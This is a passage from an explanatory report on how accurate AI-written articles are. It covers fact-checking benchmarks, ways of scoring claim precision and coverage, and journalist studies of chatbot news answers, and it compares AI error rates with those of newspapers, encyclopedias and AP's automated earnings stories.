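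Stories are an imperfect stand-in for articles. A model writing fiction has to keep track of facts it made up, while a model writing an article can go back to its sources. But those sources may contradict each other, and a model that copies from two of them can repeat the contradiction. The count also leaves out any errors that o4-mini missed.

A reviewer can find contradictions by listing every statement about each person, date and quantity in the text, and then reading down the list. This is tedious but needs no outside source. The conflict between Edna Thorley's birth year and her retirement would be easy to see if the two were on adjacent lines.

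### Arguments that don't reach their conclusion

An article can get every fact right and still fail to make its case. Fact-checking articles are a good place to look for this fault because their purpose is to explain why the evidence makes a claim true or false. CheckThat!, a recurring competition for fact-checking software, added the writing of such articles in 2026. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) gives the reason that language models write fluently at length, but their fact-checking articles lag well behind those of experts. The main weakness it identifies is "their inability to construct coherent, evidence-based arguments".

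That judgement is based on work by Sahnan and colleagues, some of whom help run CheckThat!. They began by interviewing four professional fact-checkers. One fact-checker expected an AI system to summarise the evidence instead of using it to argue about the claim.

The researchers then built QRAFT, a system with three roles. A planner takes notes from each document and makes an outline, a writer produces a draft, and an editor asks the writer ten questions about unclear passages before listing changes. Editing can run for up to five rounds. GPT-4o-mini did the planning and writing, and the larger GPT-4o did the editing. Every system in the study received the claim, the correct verdict and the documents that human fact-checkers had used, so none had to find evidence or decide whether the claim was true.

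QRAFT scored higher than the other systems on most measures in automatic tests on 1,227 claims. The researchers then collected 12 claims about climate change and asked the fact-checkers to rate four articles about a claim on a scale of 1 to 5, without telling them who or what had written each one. A fact-checking organisation had published one of the articles. The others came from QRAFT, GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt, and Storm, a system that writes articles in the style of Wikipedia.

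| Quality rated | GPT-4o-mini | Storm | QRAFT | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.41 | 3.75 | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.91 | 3.50 | 4.16 | 4.66 |
| Explains why the claim matters | 2.83 | 3.41 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| Presentation of evidence | 3.62 | 3.29 | 3.45 | 4.79 |
| Fit to publish | 3.16 | 2.00 | 3.25 | 4.83 |

QRAFT scored within about half a point of the experts on relevance and comprehensibility, and above them on explaining why the claim matters, which some fact-checking organisations don't require. It scored 1.34 points below them on the presentation of evidence and 1.58 below on fitness to publish. A model acting as judge rated QRAFT's presentation of evidence higher, at 4.56, but on the large test set rather than these 12 claims.

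The fact-checkers' comments explain the low marks. One QRAFT article dealt with a claim that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is natural. It gave a relevant figure, the amount of carbon dioxide that comes from burning fossil fuels, but didn't connect it to how much of the gas in the atmosphere comes from human activity. A reader could accept the figure and still believe the claim by assuming that natural sources are larger. The researchers had supplied the correct verdict, but the article didn't explain how the figure supported it.

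A reviewer can check any conclusion by writing down the statements that are supposed to support it and asking whether a sensible person could accept them all and still reject it. If so, a step is missing. Looking up each statement would not reveal the gap, because each one may be true.

The fact-checkers also found claims stated without qualification that the source supported only in a particular context. For example, a trial might find that a drug lowers blood pressure in men over 60, while the article says only that the drug lowers blood pressure. A hurried reviewer may approve the claim because the source is real and mentions the finding. To catch the missing qualifier, the reviewer has to read the surrounding passage in the source and check for whom, where and when the finding holds.

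Twelve claims on one subject are a small sample, and the models date from 2024. The competition provides some newer but cruder evidence. Its organisers compared each generated article with the expert's using an automatic score for entailment, which is roughly how far the statements in one text follow from the other. GPT-5-mini, with a simple prompt, scored 0.298 on 1,158 claims. The system that Truong and Tian (2026) describe in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* came third of nine teams and scored 0.295, although it cited far more of the evidence. In their trial on 200 claims, a prompt telling the model to write towards the known verdict raised the score for correct citations from 0.051 to 0.210, while entailment rose only from 0.298 to 0.311. Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026), who describe another entry in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, also name matching evidence to claims as the main remaining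 difficulty.

A score of 0.30 doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the reasoning is wrong, because two good articles can reach the same verdict through different facts. Length matters too, since the experts' articles average 2,105 words and Hasan and colleagues told their system to write 250 to 450. Truong and Tian used a model far smaller than the leading ones. These results support only the narrower conclusion that better citation did not bring the articles closer to the experts' reasoning. Another blind comparison could settle whether the strongest models of late 2026 would do better with professional fact-checkers.

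### Outdated and missing facts

Three days after Quebec's election on 5 October 2026, a committee of Canadian MPs heard that many voters had received false election information from chatbots (*Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear*, The Canadian Press, 2026). A political scientist at McGill University blamed a lack of current sources, according to Global News. Quebec's news outlets don't let chatbots read their content, so the chatbots couldn't give voters the most accurate and recent information.

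These were answers to voters, but a program that searches the web before writing an article runs into the same blocked pages and may then rely on whatever older pages it can open. An outdated statement can pass a citation check because the source may well contain it. The reviewer has to check the source's date and then search for something newer, especially where the text describes who holds an office, what a law requires or which record still stands.

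Missing facts are even harder to notice. Sahnan and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, with a simple prompt, cited only about 30 per cent of the documents it received. In the 2026 competition, GPT-5-mini scored 0.329 for covering the evidence, although it was given only the first 4,000 characters of each source.

Citing more sources doesn't necessarily fill the gaps. Truong and Tian raised that score to 0.902, partly by having their program end each article with a sentence listing the sources that had no usable text. They say that they did this to improve the score and that it involves no real use of those sources. QRAFT cited more than 90 per cent of its documents, but the fact-checkers complained that it included details irrelevant to the claim and repeated points that several sources shared.

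To find what a draft leaves out, a reviewer needs a list of the facts the article should contain, because checking the draft's sentences won't reveal omissions. The reviewer can draw the list from the sources or from knowledge of the subject, preferably before reading the draft. An editor with "date of the landing" on the list would notice that the Apollo paragraph doesn't give the date.

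## Measuring writing quality and accuracy separately

To find out how often a model gets facts wrong, researchers split its text into single claims, look for evidence on each one, label it, and report the share that the evidence supports:

factual precision = supported claims / claims checked

This way of scoring became well known through FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. According to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), researchers typically apply it to particular kinds of text, such as biographies. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, has a language model search the web for evidence.

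The constructed Apollo 11 paragraph splits conveniently into ten claims:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Apollo 11 left Cape Kennedy on 16 July 1969. | True |
| It splashed down in the Pacific on 24 July. | True |
| The flight lasted ten days. | False |
| The flight put the first people on the Moon. | True |
| Jim Lovell circled overhead in Columbia. | False |
| Armstrong took manual control of Eagle and steered it past a crater full of boulders. | True |
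| His heart rate reached 150 beats a minute during the descent. | True |
| Armstrong and Aldrin spent 21 hours and 36 minutes on the lunar surface. | True |
| They planted a flag, set up instruments and gathered samples. | True |
| They brought home 47.5 kilograms of rock and soil. | False |

Seven of the ten are true, so the factual precision is 70 per cent and the claim error rate is 30 per cent.

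Only three of the paragraph's five planted faults lowered the score, though. The heart rate passes because it is true, even though the cited overview doesn't contain it. To catch that fault, a checker would have to check whether the cited source supports the claim. The figure of 21 hours and 36 minutes was misleading only next to the flag and the samples, so it passes once the text is split and they are separated.

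The score also depends on how finely the checker splits the text. Suppose a second checker separates the place of the launch from its date, does the same for the splashdown, treats taking control and steering past the crater as two claims, and counts the flag, the instruments and the samples separately. This gives fifteen claims, twelve of them true, so the same paragraph now scores 80 per cent. Scores are comparable only when the same procedure produced them. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) try to standardise the splitting in *NewsBench*, a test of answers to questions about political news. They keep a claim only if it makes sense alone, is specific enough to check, makes a single assertion and preserves the meaning of the original.

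### Claims that nobody can check

Checkers sometimes find nothing that confirms or contradicts a claim. *NewsBench* counts such claims as true, because its experts marked a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicted it. Under that rule, an invented birthday for Edna Thorley would count as true if checkers found no record of the real one.

*LLMPEDIA* (2026) uses a third label, "unverifiable", which makes a large difference to its results. The project has language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, working outward from a starting point to increasingly obscure subjects. Its audit covered 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. The share of claims judged true fell from 94 per cent close to the starting point to 56 per cent far from it. The false share stayed under 2 per cent throughout, so almost all of the drop came from claims the audit couldn't verify.

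A checker can call a claim false only after finding evidence that contradicts it, and on obscure subjects there is often none. Models are also trained on the fewest documents about these subjects, so more of their output is guesswork. *LLMPEDIA* is therefore too generous in concluding that the model doesn't assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that outside evidence doesn't cover the model's knowledge. For the most obscure articles, the results show only that the true error rate is between almost nothing and 44 per cent.

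### Why precision says nothing about coverage

A writer can raise factual precision by saying less. Without its three false claims, the Apollo paragraph would score seven out of seven, or 100 per cent, and it would still score 100 per cent if it mentioned only the launch.

Measuring coverage takes a second list, drawn from something other than the text:

coverage = listed facts that appear in the text / all listed facts

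If an editor lists 20 important facts about the mission, including the seven true claims, the shortened paragraph covers 35 per cent of the list and the single sentence covers 5 per cent. Deciding what belongs on the list is the hard part, but the editor can base it on a good article by someone else.

### Deep research systems against Wikipedia

Wikipedia gives the label "Good Article" to articles that pass a review whose criteria include clear prose, verifiability, breadth and neutrality. *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used these articles as the human standard. From 304 Good Articles created between 1 March and 1 December 2025, it selected 100 with many references and a detailed structure. In mid-December 2025, deep research systems wrote articles on the same 100 subjects, with instructions not to search or read Wikipedia. The Wikipedia articles were recent enough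 that the systems' models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

They scored the writing and the facts separately. They judged the writing on 39 criteria from Wikipedia's guidelines: 21 on prose, 10 on neutrality and 8 on breadth. One is whether the opening section stands on its own as an overview, and another is whether the article avoids puffery such as "iconic" and "world-class". Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, compared the Wikipedia article with the generated one and had to pick a winner on every criterion. The writing score is the percentage of criteria that the generated article won, so 50 would mean the two were level.

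A smaller Google model checked the facts. To score coverage, it listed the facts in each Wikipedia article and looked for them in the generated article. It also compared the generated article's statements with the pages cited for them and counted the statements that contradicted Wikipedia.

| System | Writing score | Cited statements supported | Statements conflicting with Wikipedia | Wikipedia facts covered |
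|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 58.3 | 67.0% | 7.6% | 28.8% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 53.6 | 67.6% | 10.5% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 35.2 | 41.7% | 7.8% | 30.8% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 31.1 | 57.4% | 9.1% | 25.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 27.4 | 28.3% | 7.7% | 29.2% |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 20.7 | 7.3% | 24.7% | 7.1% |

(LangChain's system is an open-source framework that can run on different models. The table omits five other systems, none of which scored above 29 for writing.)

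Gemini 3 Pro's articles beat the human-written ones on 58 per cent of the writing criteria. But a third of Gemini's cited statements were not supported by the pages cited, about one statement in thirteen contradicted Wikipedia, and the articles left out more than 70 per cent of Wikipedia's facts.

Gemini 3 Pro's writing score was about two-thirds higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and its citations were also considerably better. But the share of statements that contradicted Wikipedia barely changed, falling from 7.8 to 7.6 per cent, and coverage fell slightly. Anyone who judged the two systems by reading their articles would have seen a large improvement and could easily have assumed that the facts had improved as much.

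Writing and accuracy can improve together. When the LangChain framework ran on GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1, every score improved, and the share of statements conflicting with Wikipedia fell by more than half. But better writing is a poor guide to how much accuracy has changed.

The cited pages contradicted 4.2 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's statements and neither supported nor contradicted about another 29 per cent. Wiki Education also found statements in student articles that failed verification, meaning that the cited source did not support them.

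The judge preferred Gemini 3 Pro's articles on 67 per cent of the breadth criteria, although they contained only 29 per cent of Wikipedia's facts. To meet those criteria, an article must address the main aspects of its subject, give each major subtopic a section and stay on topic, which it can do with few of the details. In an article on parasitic ants that Wang and colleagues examined closely, all the systems gave the general definitions but missed exact quantities such as gene counts. A reader who doesn't already know about the gene counts has no reason to notice that they are missing. Some of the gap may also be a matter of choice, since two good writers would not pick identical facts. No human author took the same test, so we don't know what an independent expert would score.

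The exact figures are uncertain. The judge agreed with human annotators on 84 per cent of 390 decisions, all from ten pairs of articles, so it is safer to read a score of 58 as "about level with the human article" than as a win. The judge and the winning system also came from the same company, although the runner-up used an OpenAI model.

The citation score is probably too low. Wang and colleagues caution that paywalls and other access problems may have affected it, and treat it as a supplementary measure. A system also loses marks if it cites only some of the pages it used, which they suggest is why Perplexity scored low. They didn't run the same check on the Wikipedia articles, so the test doesn't show how far 67 per cent falls below what human editors achieve.

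Using Wikipedia as the standard of truth can make a system look less or more accurate than it is. Where an article disagrees with Wikipedia, Wikipedia may be wrong. But the 7.6 per cent counts only statements that conflict with Wikipedia, so it leaves out any false statements on points Wikipedia does not cover.

Gemini 3 Pro cited the forbidden Wikipedia article for 23 per cent of its statements. The researchers excluded those statements before measuring coverage, so the full generated article probably contained more than 29 per cent of the facts.

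On average, the systems won 17 per cent of the writing criteria in history and 56 per cent in philosophy and religion. They tended to do better on subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more views (a correlation of 0.48). Wang and colleagues think this is because information on popular subjects is easier to find on the web.

### Journalists' ratings of news answers

Language models did most of the judging in *Wiki Live Challenge*, whereas *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the largest studies of AI and news, relied on professional journalists. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and published it in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity had generated in May and June 2025. The journalists didn't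 know which assistant had written which answer, according to the German broadcaster DW (2025), which took part.

The journalists reviewed 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They marked each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, separating opinion from fact, and editorialising, which here means adding a slant that the source doesn't have. They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the answers, and a significant accuracy issue in 20 per cent. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 per cent.

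Gemini raised the overall rate of significant sourcing issues, which appeared in 72 per cent of its answers, against 15 to 24 per cent for the other assistants. All four had similar rates of accuracy issues, between 18 and 22 per cent, so switching assistants would have made little difference to accuracy.

The question made much more difference. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 47 per cent of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, a number that kept changing in the news.

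Many of the errors were out-of-date facts. Five weeks after Pope Francis died, three assistants still named him as the current pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Other answers misquoted people. Perplexity quoted the trade union leader Sharon Graham as saying "drastic pay reductions", but the BBC article it cited quoted her as saying "savage pay cuts". Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 per cent had a significant issue with the quotation's accuracy.

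Readers could see little sign of these problems in the writing. Journalists at the Georgian broadcaster GPB said that ChatGPT and Gemini in particular produced answers that "read like polished news articles". The assistants also refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

The BBC had run a smaller study of the same assistants about six months earlier, so results for its own questions can be compared. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent, and the share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31 to 25 per cent. The first round had 362 answers and the second had 237, so the fall in accuracy issues could be due to chance, but the larger fall in issues overall is unlikely to be. The first round used paid or business versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, which, if anything, should have made the second-round results worse.

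The journalists marked whole answers rather than individual claims, so the 20 per cent is not a claim error rate, and one serious error could count the same as five. The answers were also short, and an article contains many more claims that could be wrong. The assistants were told to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the broadcaster's journalists marked the answers. They were well placed to spot a distorted quotation, but they had a stake in the results. The study also included no answers by human journalists for comparison.

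No repeat of the study seems to have appeared in 2026. In its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU said that it and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026 the trade magazine Advanced Television still cited the October 2025 figures in *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

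The nearest substitute is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six chatbots with web search over two weeks in February 2026. The chatbots answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News stories in six languages. Four of them got more than 90 per cent right, and the best got 95.6 per cent. When the answer options were removed from one day's questions, the best systems' accuracy fell by 11 to 13 per cent. That condition is closer to writing an article, where there are no answer options to choose from.

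More than 70 per cent of the errors came from failing to find the right source. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always took the correct answer from it. The researchers also asked questions that contained a small false detail. Chatbots that had scored 88 to 96 per cent on ordinary questions scored 19 to 70 per cent on these, and the most easily misled one accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time. An editor who misremembers something when requesting an article from such a system may therefore receive an article that states the mistake as fact.

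### Where the models stood in late 2026

*NewsBench* gives claim error rates for more recent models. In May 2026 Wilde and colleagues asked four models 3,135 questions about politics and current events. They gave the models web search and told them to be accurate, be concise and say when they were unsure. One automated judge checked the claims in each answer, and another rated the kinds of sources cited.

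| Model | Claims that were false | Answers with a false claim | Claims per answer | Source quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85% | 8.9% | 13.9 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.07% | 24.6% | 11.5 | 78.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.62% | 42.9% | 19.0 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.30% | 41.1% | 17.0 | 81.5 |

GPT-5.5 got fewer than one claim in a hundred wrong, but about one in eleven of its answers contained a false claim. The other three had claim error rates roughly four to five times as high.

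Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score for source quality and also the highest share of false claims. The score depends on the type of source, such as scholarly or informal, and on whether a state controls the outlet, but not on whether the source contains the claim. An editor who only skimmed the references would therefore have been most reassured by Opus 4.7's articles.

The 0.85 per cent figure may be unreliable because the judge runs on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 was partly evaluating its own output. A model that makes an error while writing may well repeat it while checking, though the judge can search the web, which should help.

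The judge also rejects some claims that experts accept. These accounted for most of its disagreements with the experts on a test set of about 300 claims, where it agreed with them 74 per cent of the time. The test claims must have been much harder than those in ordinary answers, because the judge rejected roughly a quarter of the claims that the experts had passed, compared with fewer than one in twenty claims in the main results. Some of these rejections were reasonable. For example, one rejected claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

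The experts didn't agree with one another very well either, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Much of the disagreement was over how strict to be, as with a claim that "most states" openly hold a certain view of the UN Security Council. The results seem to support only rough figures of about 1 per cent for the best model of spring 2026 and a few per cent for its rivals, on short answers with web search.

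GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 came out after that test and may well do better. The tests from autumn 2026 are narrower. The company Vectara has models summarise a document and checks whether the summary adds anything that the document doesn't support. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), which cites the company's leaderboard for 22 October 2026, between 6.5 and 19.2 per cent of summaries by the latest models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic contained such additions. These are shares of summaries, not of claims, so they can't be compared with the *NewsBench* figures. But they show that finding the right source is not enough. The chatbots in Suzgun and colleagues' test rarely went wrong once they had the right source, probably because they had to extract only one fact, while a summary involves many.

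*LongSearchEval* (2026) tests questions that take long web searches. The models averaged between 9 and 22 searches each, and GPT-6.1 Sol came first with an answer precision of 68 per cent. All the models used the same search interface, so the companies' own products might do better.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models, including some of the newest, 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and the researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The models had no search or other tools.

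The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then measured how often a model got a whole group right, which meant answering all four variants correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in total. On that measure the same five averaged 86 per cent, from 80.5 for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If each answer had an independent 3 per cent chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right only about 61 per cent of the time. The actual figure is higher because the failures are concentrated on particular questions.

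People working alone with pen and paper answered 91 per cent of the questions correctly in their original versions, even though the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three in four people could solve. So the best models did better on a single try than a typical person.

Most of the questions involve a picture, and misreading pictures accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so these percentages are not error rates for articles. On text-only groups, the top nine models scored between 83 and 97 per cent for consistency. The unevenness of the failures matters more for articles. Among the top 12 models, when a group contained a failure, usually only one of the four variants was affected, and the model got the other three right every time. A reviewer who finds three similar passages accurate has therefore learned less about the fourth than it might seem.

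In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. A generated article about an event that closely resembles a more famous one may contain the same kind of error.

The wrong answers often showed no sign of doubt. Kelly and colleagues used a model to label them, and by its labels, 39 per cent of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives, compared with 14 per cent for Google's and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't label the correct answers this way, so it isn't clear whether hedging was more common in wrong answers.

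## What error rate would allow publication without checking

The best model of spring 2026 got about 1 per cent of its claims wrong in short answers about the news. That may sound low enough to publish unchecked, but a full-length article gives a model many more chances to go wrong. Suppose each claim has the same probability p of being wrong, and an error in one claim makes an error in the next no more or less likely. An article with n claims is free of errors only if all n are right, which has a probability of (1 − p)^n. So:

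article error rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an article makes 100 claims and the claim error rate is 1 per cent, the chance that every claim is right is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. About 63 per cent of such articles therefore contain at least one error. The table gives the article error rate for three lengths.

| Claim error rate | 20 claims | 100 claims | 300 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |
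| 2% | 33% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 5% | 14% |

A publisher who wants 95 per cent of 100-claim articles to be free of errors needs a claim error rate of about 0.05 per cent, or one wrong claim in 2,000. A model that gets 1 per cent of claims wrong would have to make about a twentieth as many errors.

### When errors cluster

Errors often come in groups. A program that confuses the town clerk Edna Thorley with another woman of the same name may get her birthplace, parents, school and first job wrong in one article, then make no mistakes in the next ten.

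Clustering changes how many articles contain errors, even though the average stays at one error per article (100 claims × 1 per cent). If errors always came in groups of five, there would be one group for every five articles on average, and only about 18 per cent of articles would have any errors. If errors were clustered as tightly as possible, every claim would be wrong in 1 per cent of articles and the rest would have no errors. If they were spread evenly, every article would have exactly one. A claim error rate of 1 per cent is therefore compatible with any article error rate from 1 to 100 per cent, so a publisher has to count flawed articles directly to find the article error rate.

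The *NewsBench* results suggest that false claims cluster moderately within answers. Based on GPT-5.5's claim error rate and average answer length, the formula predicts that 11 per cent of its answers would contain at least one false claim, but 8.9 per cent did. For Claude Opus 4.7, the formula predicts 53 per cent, but the actual figure was 41 per cent. Part of each gap comes from variation in answer length, which, like clustering, leaves more answers without false claims than the formula predicts.

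Clustering of errors in a few articles helps a publisher most when it can identify those articles beforehand, for example because the subject is obscure or the story is still changing. Otherwise, the publisher has fewer flawed articles, but each contains more errors.

### What a review leaves behind

If a share p of claims are wrong and reviewers correct a share d of those errors, the remaining error rate is p(1 − d). For example, if 2 per cent of claims are wrong and reviewers correct 80 per cent of the errors, the error rate falls to 0.4 per cent. The share of 100-claim articles with at least one error then falls from 87 to 33 per cent.

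For 95 per cent of these articles to be free of errors, the reviewer would have to catch about 97 per cent of errors. If the reviewer still caught 80 per cent, the publisher would need a system that gets only about 0.26 per cent of claims wrong in its drafts. A second, independent reviewer with the same catch rate would find 80 per cent of the errors the first one missed. Together they would catch 96 per cent, leaving errors in about 8 per cent of articles. The gain would be smaller if both reviewers tended to overlook the same errors.

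### A threshold and its retraction

The 95 per cent target is arbitrary, and it is hard to say what it should be. Thomson and Reiter proposed a target in 2020, after counting the errors in 21 basketball reports, averaging 289 words, by three systems that had learned to write from examples. Eighteen people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, tried the qualifying test. Ten made no effort, four failed, and one passed but took no further work. The remaining three marked the errors in every report.

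Thomson and Reiter found 418 errors, about 20 per report, including 184 wrong numbers and 105 wrong names. They wrote that sports stories would almost certainly need to average fewer than one error each to be published, and that 0.1 would be a better target. For medical reports that support doctors' decisions, they suggested fewer than 0.001 errors per report. They gave no evidence for these limits and had not yet run the same check on human writing.

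In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) had annotators check 40 stories by human writers. Because they expected very few errors, the researchers planted 355 of their own to keep the annotators alert. The annotators found 94 per cent of the planted errors and 63 real ones, an average of 1.58 real errors per story, excluding statements that nobody could check. On the same basis, the three generating systems averaged between 16 and 23 errors per report in a larger set.

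Many of the human errors were copying mistakes. One writer gave a player 43 minutes on court instead of 34, and others seem to have taken a figure from the wrong row or column. A few errors were matters of judgement. For example, the annotators objected to calling a team "desperate" when it had won half its games.

In *Humans make mistakes too*, Reiter withdrew the threshold of one error per story, with a "mea culpa" for having written the sentence himself. The threshold clearly misdescribed what professionals publish. But the editors and readers of those 40 stories presumably didn't know about most of the errors, so their publication doesn't show that anyone would knowingly accept 1.58 errors per story.

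Reiter also describes an experiment in which doctors corrected summaries of mock consultations, including some summaries written by other doctors. They marked an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in each human-written summary. Some of these marked errors were the correctors' own mistakes, and others were reasonable inferences. Even so, the error rate was far above 0.001.

### Error rates in newspapers and encyclopedias

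Since 1936, American researchers have sent published newspaper stories to people named in them and asked what was wrong. Scott Maier of the University of Oregon published one of the largest of these studies in 2005, covering 14 newspapers. According to Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, 3,287 of the 4,800 people contacted replied, and they reported factual errors in 48 per cent of the stories.

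The share of stories with errors rises to 61 per cent when complaints such as missing information or sensationalism are included. The average with these included was 1.36 errors per story, according to Stray, a journalist who reproduces Maier's table of eight such studies. The lowest share in the table is 41 per cent. If 1.36 errors per story had fallen at random, about 74 per cent of stories would have had at least one, so newspaper errors seem to cluster too.

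Tillinghast warns in *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* that even on factual matters, some people quoted in a story compare it with their own version of what ought to be true. Misquotation, the most common factual complaint in Maier's study, is especially open to this problem because a speaker may remember the conversation differently or regret it.

But sources can miss errors in parts of a story they know nothing about. In a 2009 Irish study that Porlezza and colleagues mention, researchers also checked 54 newspaper items themselves. They found errors in 29, close to the rate sources had reported in the United States. Most newspaper errors seem to be small. Maier's sources gave factual errors an average severity of 2.8 on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major).

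The best-known count of errors in encyclopedias comes from the journal Nature, which in 2005 sent experts pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica without telling them which was which. In the 42 usable reviews, the experts listed 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per article) and 123 in Britannica (about three per article). They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia.

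Wikipedia's article on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev had 19 errors and Britannica's had 8, both far above the averages. Reagle, in *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, found a correlation of 0.574 between the two encyclopedias' error counts by topic. Some subjects may be harder to get right, or some reviewers may be pickier.

Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded that Nature retract its study. One reviewer had received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and had listed omissions that the rest of the article covered. Some of the texts reviewed came from a yearbook or a students' edition. Nature hadn't checked its reviewers' claims, and one reviewer had marked Britannica's correct spelling of Crotone, an Italian town, as an error.

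Nature (2006) refused to retract. It replied that the reviewers didn't know which encyclopedia they were reading, so their mistakes would not have favoured either one. It also said that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' criticisms.

That is a good defence of the comparison, but it doesn't make either total correct, and a publisher who wants a human baseline needs accurate totals. Even if Britannica were right to dispute half of the 123 faults listed against it, the rest would average about 1.5 per article, including omissions.

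### How the Associated Press stopped checking every story

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies other outlets, published thousands of automated stories without reading each one first. Until 2014, its staff wrote about 300 reports on companies' earnings each quarter. *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories* (Colford) announced that software would produce up to 4,400, each 150 to 300 words long.

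The software, Wordsmith, was a rule-based program rather than a language model, and it chose from a fixed stock of words and phrases by following rules set by AP's journalists. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* explains how the journalists worked out in advance which stories the figures could lead to, such as a profit or a loss, or a result above or below analysts' forecasts. They also set exact ranges for calling the gap between a result and a forecast large or small. Zacks Investment Research, a financial data company, supplied the figures in a standard form.

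In the first quarter, AP editors checked the data and wording of every story before it went out. White reports in *Automated earnings stories multiply* that testing exposed a fair number of errors, and that AP worked with the two companies to stop them from recurring. By 2015 most stories went out without an editor reading them. AP had planned from the start to move to spot checks once it had dealt with the early problems.

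Lou Ferrara, the AP editor who oversaw the project, said automation cut the error rate from about 7 per cent to about 1 per cent, mostly by removing typing errors and transposed digits. Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016) reports these figures, but adds that a web search brought up thousands of corrections to automated stories, most of them minor. AP said only two published errors came from the algorithm, and the rest from the data.

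Bad data could still cause serious errors. In July 2015 Netflix split each of its shares into seven, but the data sent to Wordsmith didn't reflect the split. The resulting story reported a 71 per cent fall in the share price, which had more than doubled that year. Wordsmith had no rule for flagging such an odd figure.

The low error rate was also easier to reach because the stories were short. An AP earnings report on Apple from January 2015 contains roughly a dozen claims. If that is typical, and Ferrara's 1 per cent is a share of stories, about 0.08 per cent of claims were wrong. At that rate, about 8 per cent of articles with 100 claims would contain an error.

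The larger obstacle to matching AP's success when generating free-form articles is that a language model doesn't work from fixed rules. When AP's editors checked one story, they were also checking the rules behind thousands of others. Thomson and colleagues note that errors in rule-based systems are bugs in the code or mistakes in the source data, and once developers fix a bug, it stays fixed. No single line of code causes a language model's mistake about Edna Thorley's birthplace, so an editor can correct the article, but the model may make a similar mistake in the next one.

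AP's journalists also knew in advance every kind of claim a story could contain, and they had a database to check those claims against. A free-form article can make any kind of claim and draw on sources that disagree. For this reason, AP kept its stories simple and left out analysis of the factors behind a company's results. Publishers are likely to want a language model for such analysis.

One quarter's earnings story is much like the next, so past accuracy is a good guide to future accuracy. An accurate article on parasitic ants is much weaker evidence that an article on tariffs will be accurate. Even AP's templates and data feeds needed continuing maintenance, and journalists still had to watch for errors after the stories went out, according to Nieman Lab. A company may also replace its language model within months, and the new model may not be accurate on the same subjects as the old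 one.

A narrow version of AP's method could still work. For example, a language model could turn a table of match results into prose, and a program could check every score in the text against the table. This check would cover less of the article as the model added more information that isn't in the table.

### Whether to match people or beat them

After the basketball study, Reiter suggested that generated texts should perhaps be at least as accurate as human ones. This seems fair to readers, who are no worse off if a machine that replaces a writer makes the same errors at the same rate.

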